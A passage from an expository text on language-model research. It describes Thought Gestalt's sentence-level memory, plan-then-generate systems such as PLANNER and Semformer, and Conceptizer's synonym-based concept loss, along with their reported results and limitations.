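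### Sentences as memory

A group of four tokens is far smaller than a sentence. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) built a model that works with sentences but still writes tokens. They call it Thought Gestalt, after the idea in psychology that people remember the gist of what they read and soon forget the exact words.

A splitting program first divides the text into sentences and cuts any that exceed 64 tokens. The model then handles one sentence at a time:

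1. It predicts the sentence's tokens from left to right. It can look back at the earlier tokens of this sentence, and at a memory of up to 40 earlier sentences, each stored as one list of numbers.
2. At the end of the sentence, it takes the hidden state at an end marker in its seventh layer and converts it into a new list.
3. It adds this list to the memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full.

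The model has no access to the words of earlier sentences, so when it writes the friend's reply, it gets "I think Jane's train is late" only as one list of numbers. If that list doesn't encode who is late, the model will have trouble predicting "she's". Training then traces the error back through the memory and adjusts how the list is formed. The model is trained only to predict the next token, whereas the Large Concept Model relies on a separate, fixed encoder.

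The model forms each list after consulting the memory, so, unlike SONAR, it can represent "Yes" differently after different questions.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland compared Thought Gestalt with GPT-2 models of matched size, trained on the same Wikipedia text. The average sentence has about 25 tokens, so 40 sentences cover about as much text as GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens. With 50 million training tokens and 85 million parameters, Thought Gestalt had a perplexity of 23.2 and GPT-2 had 24.0, a reduction of about 0.05 bits per token out of 4.6. They estimate that GPT-2 would need 5% to 8% more text to match Thought Gestalt. In a separate test with smaller models, they estimate that it would need 33% to 42% more parameters.

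Adding sentence markers to GPT-2 did not reproduce the gain, so knowing where sentences end isn't enough. The gain shrank when fixed runs of tokens replaced sentences in the same design. Few experiments change only the boundaries of the larger unit, and this one favours sentence boundaries over fixed lengths. The gain also depended on letting later prediction errors adjust how earlier sentences were stored.

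They also trained models on father-son relations and tested them in the reverse direction. Models often learn "A is B" without being able to infer "B is A". Thought Gestalt improved on the reverse test faster than GPT-2.

The experiments are tiny by current standards, using less than a hundred-thousandth as much training text as NCP-ArchPreview. They don't cover summaries or conversations, so it isn't known how the model would handle a task that needs an exact figure from twenty sentences earlier. A list of numbers that stores the gist of a passage could easily lose the figure.

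### Planning before writing

In "plan-then-generate" systems, as Wyatt and colleagues call them, the larger unit is a plan for the whole answer, which the model creates first and then uses to guide the writing of tokens. PLANNER uses diffusion to produce embeddings for a paragraph, and a token model then writes the paragraph from them. Semformer inserts special planning tokens before the answer and trains them to predict a compact representation of its meaning. These units are closer to an idea than any group of four tokens, and both projects included summarisation in their tests. But a plan also gives the model extra computation before it starts to write, and ordinary token models already plan a little, as the rhyming experiments show. So when a planning system beats an ordinary model, we can't tell whether the size of the plan was responsible. The gain from paragraph plans in Barrault and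 colleagues' own test was also very small.

### Rewarding every word with the right meaning

Larger units wouldn't solve another problem with next-token prediction. A writer can often choose among several words with the same meaning, but training rewards only the one that appears in the text. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) keeps the tokens and adds a reward for the meaning. It defines a "concept" as a set of words that can replace one another in some contexts.

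The 9,061 concepts come from English educational web pages. Two language models and the dictionary WordNet proposed synonyms for words in particular sentences, and a third language model kept those that fitted. A program then merged overlapping sets of synonyms. Every model uses the same list of concepts, and a word can belong to many of them.

In their main example, a text reads "practice the following sun" and the next word is "safety". The unmodified Llama model with 1 billion parameters gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32.1% each. Ordinary training raises "safety" and lowers "protection" as if it were a mistake. The concept loss works differently:

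1. The judging model accepts "protection", "prevention" and "care" as replacements in this sentence. Each gets a weight for how often the judge accepted it across all the sentences with "safety". The weights are 0.96, 0.63 and 0.11, and "safety" itself gets 1.
2. Divided by their total of 2.70, the weights become shares of 37% for "safety", 36% for "protection", 23% for "prevention" and 4% for "care".
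3. The concept that best fits these words is number 1450, which includes "safety", "protection" and "security". It receives all of the share for "safety" and about half of the shares for "protection" and "prevention". This gives it a target of 68.7%, and the remainder goes to other concepts that contain the synonyms.
4. The program converts the model's word probabilities into concept probabilities by dividing each word's probability equally among its concepts. "Safety" belongs to nine and "protection" to 22, so concept 1450 gets about 32.1/9 + 32.1/22, or 5.0%. Small amounts from other words bring it to 5.23%.
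5. Training pushes the 5.23% towards 68.7%, using the error

concept error = −Σ target(c) · log P(c)

where the sum covers all concepts c. The first step raises the model's score for "safety" by 0.19 units and for "protection" by 0.02. Next-token training alone would lower the score for "protection" by 0.32 at the same point. The full training target adds 0.6 times the concept error to the next-token error, plus a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour at other positions.

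After 50,000 steps, Zheng and Shani compared the probabilities at this position with those of the same model after ordinary further training:

| Next word | Ordinary training | Conceptizer |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 34.02% | 25.54% |
| protection | 38.55% | 42.11% |
| care | 1.03% | 1.85% |

In this example, Conceptizer raised the probability of the synonyms but reduced the probability of the word that actually occurs by a larger amount. The three words have a combined probability of 69.5% with Conceptizer and 73.6% with ordinary training.

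The broader results are better. Zheng and Shani trained nine Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On unseen text, Conceptizer gave both the actual word and its synonyms higher probabilities than ordinary training did. It also beat a control with randomly chosen synonyms, so the meaning of the words mattered. It did better in 26 of 27 comparisons on tests of knowledge and sentiment, and about the same on common-sense questions. The tests did not include summaries or conversations, though a reward for paraphrase could plausibly help with both.

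Conceptizer's unit is a single word, so it doesn't create larger units. It applies only where the next content word is one token, and it discards any synonym that the tokeniser splits. A model could learn from it that "cancelled" and "postponed" are close in some sentences, but the two-token expression "fell through" would never count as another way to say "cancelled".
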